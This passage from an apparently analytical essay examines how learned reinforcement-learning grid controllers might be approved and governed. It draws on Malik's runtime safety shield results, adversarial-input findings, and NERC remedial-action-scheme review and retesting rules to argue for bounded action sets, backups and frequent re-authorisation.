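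HADREC also had a hybrid version that switched between learned and rule-based control. This design resembles simplex, but the final report describes no proof that the switch always happens in time. PNNL tested the hybrid on 110 cases from the Texas grid, including extreme faults. The report says the hybrid met its targets and leaves the detailed results to separate technical reports.

While HADREC was under way, Cassiadoro and colleagues concluded that most AI techniques proposed for power systems had never reached real use. The obstacles they listed included the grid's constantly changing layout, a shortage of data on rare events, and poor information about protection equipment such as remedial action schemes. If a controller was trained without those schemes, one could activate and change the grid in ways the training didn't cover.

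More recent work adds explicit checks on the learned controller. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained controllers on a small simulated grid and added a "shield" that blocks an action if a one-step simulation predicts an overload. In the best design, the learned part chose only high-level goals. Each run lasted up to 200 steps.

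| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid after losing a line | Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid after losing a line | Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid after losing a line | High-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, new to the controller | Learned, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
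| Large grid, new to the controller | High-level, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Large grid, new to the controller | High-level, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

Malik concludes that unshielded learning isn't good enough for grid control. The small-grid results support this, but on the large grid the unshielded learned controller survived every step and did almost as well as the best design. Malik also presents the shield as a hard guarantee, yet lines reached 114% of their ratings with the shield on. When the shield vetoed an action, it substituted no action, which can't remove an overload that the lost line has already caused. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the test, so the results don't show how well it would work with a wrong model.

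Other successors test faster control. The controller in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) steadied generators after eight simulated faults, three of which were not in its training. Those three took 7 to 12 seconds, about as long as or less than some of the faults used in training. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains an agent to prevent overloads and dampen oscillations at the same time, and tests it on unfamiliar patterns of demand. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) adds human corrections to the training, which made voltage violations less severe in simulation but did not eliminate them, so something else must stop those that remain.

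### Whether approving a learned policy approves its actions

One objection is that approving a learned policy isn't the same as approving what it does. A policy is a rule for turning measurements into actions, and no reviewer has looked at every action a neural network might take. In Chehade and Zhu's 186-line test grid, where a plan may open as many as three lines, there could be more than a million plans for each state of the grid, and the number of states is practically unlimited.

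Supporters can reply that engineers also approve relay rules without foreseeing every event the relays will respond to. That's true, and relays can fail in just the way critics of AI fear. In 2003, relay settings caused widespread trips in conditions that only resembled faults.

But a relay's rule is simple enough that an engineer can work out its response to any voltage and current without testing each one. If the relay trips the breaker at one impedance, it also does so at any lower impedance in the same direction. With a neural network, an engineer can't safely infer the response to one input from the response to a similar one. Damare and colleagues searched for slightly altered inputs that would make their well-trained network propose a dangerous command. They succeeded at most 0.008% of the time, but the inputs they found were close to ones that the network handled safely.

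Engineers can also study the damage a relay could do by tripping at the wrong moment, because it usually controls one or a few breakers. A policy that can open any line has too many possible mistakes to study this way. Many relays with similar settings can make the same mistake, as in 2003, but identical copies of an AI controller would share all their faults.

Testing can't rule out every failure. If a controller passed 110 randomly chosen cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%. A high score on familiar conditions also may not carry over to new ones. In *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025), a purely data-driven program judged whether the grid's frequency would stay safe. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 94% under conditions left out of its training. The error rate doubled, though the paper's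 word for the drop, "catastrophic", seems too strong. A version that also used physical knowledge stayed accurate.

So the comparison with relays works only if reviewers can establish the worst the AI can do, as they do for a relay. They can do this when the AI is limited by a short list of actions, a narrow range or a simplex backup, because those limits hold whatever the AI proposes, but not when its policy is unrestricted, however well it performs in tests. With such limits, the company has approved a defined class of actions and can use test results to estimate how useful the AI is likely to be within that class.

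### Wrong operation, expiry and review

Automatic equipment can act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should. Under a separate NERC standard, owners of protection equipment must determine whether each operation was correct, as MRO's *PRC-004-5 Standard Application Guide* explains. "Correct" means that the equipment worked as designed, which isn't enough to show that it helped. The automatic schemes in the 2011 Southwest blackout worked as designed and made the blackout worse.

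NERC requires a broader review of remedial action schemes. Within 120 days of a scheme operating or failing to operate, its owner must help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it caused any harm. If the review finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to develop a plan to correct it.

For an AI that acts 20 times a day, 120 days would allow 2,400 more actions before the first review was due. A company should check a sample every day and suspend the AI's authority after a serious mistake, with a conventional scheme ready to take over. Counting how often the shield intervenes, as Malik suggests, would give operators a useful early warning, because a sudden increase could mean that the grid had moved outside the conditions the AI was trained for. On the small grid, the poorly matched controller needed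 almost 100 times as many vetoes as the best one.

Approvals of remedial action schemes don't expire, but planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. Owners must also test each scheme every six years, or every twelve if it has limited impact. These intervals suit a scheme whose logic stays the same. An AI's authority to move generation should lapse much sooner, for example at the end of each shift or whenever a nearby line goes out of service, since the outage can change $s$. Having to re-arm the AI would also remind the incoming operator what it is allowed to do.

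Changes to a scheme's logic, its actions or the events it monitors need new approval from the reliability coordinator, but correcting an error in the logic or changing a threshold doesn't. An owner could lower the 500-megawatt arming level to 450 without new approval. This exemption makes sense when an engineer changes one number after a study, but less so for the program in *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024), which continually adjusts the thresholds of existing voltage protection to counter attacks. Installing the program would presumably need approval as a change of logic, but its later adjustments wouldn't. The reviewers should therefore set upper and lower limits for every threshold it can change.

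Retraining raises the same problem, because the owner can describe it as correcting errors even though it can change a neural network's response to any event. If the approval rested on the network's test results, the company should repeat the tests and the review after each retraining. If the approval rested on a verified backup or on limits that hold for any proposal, the company can retrain the network freely, but any change to the backup, the limits or the grid model behind them needs a new review.
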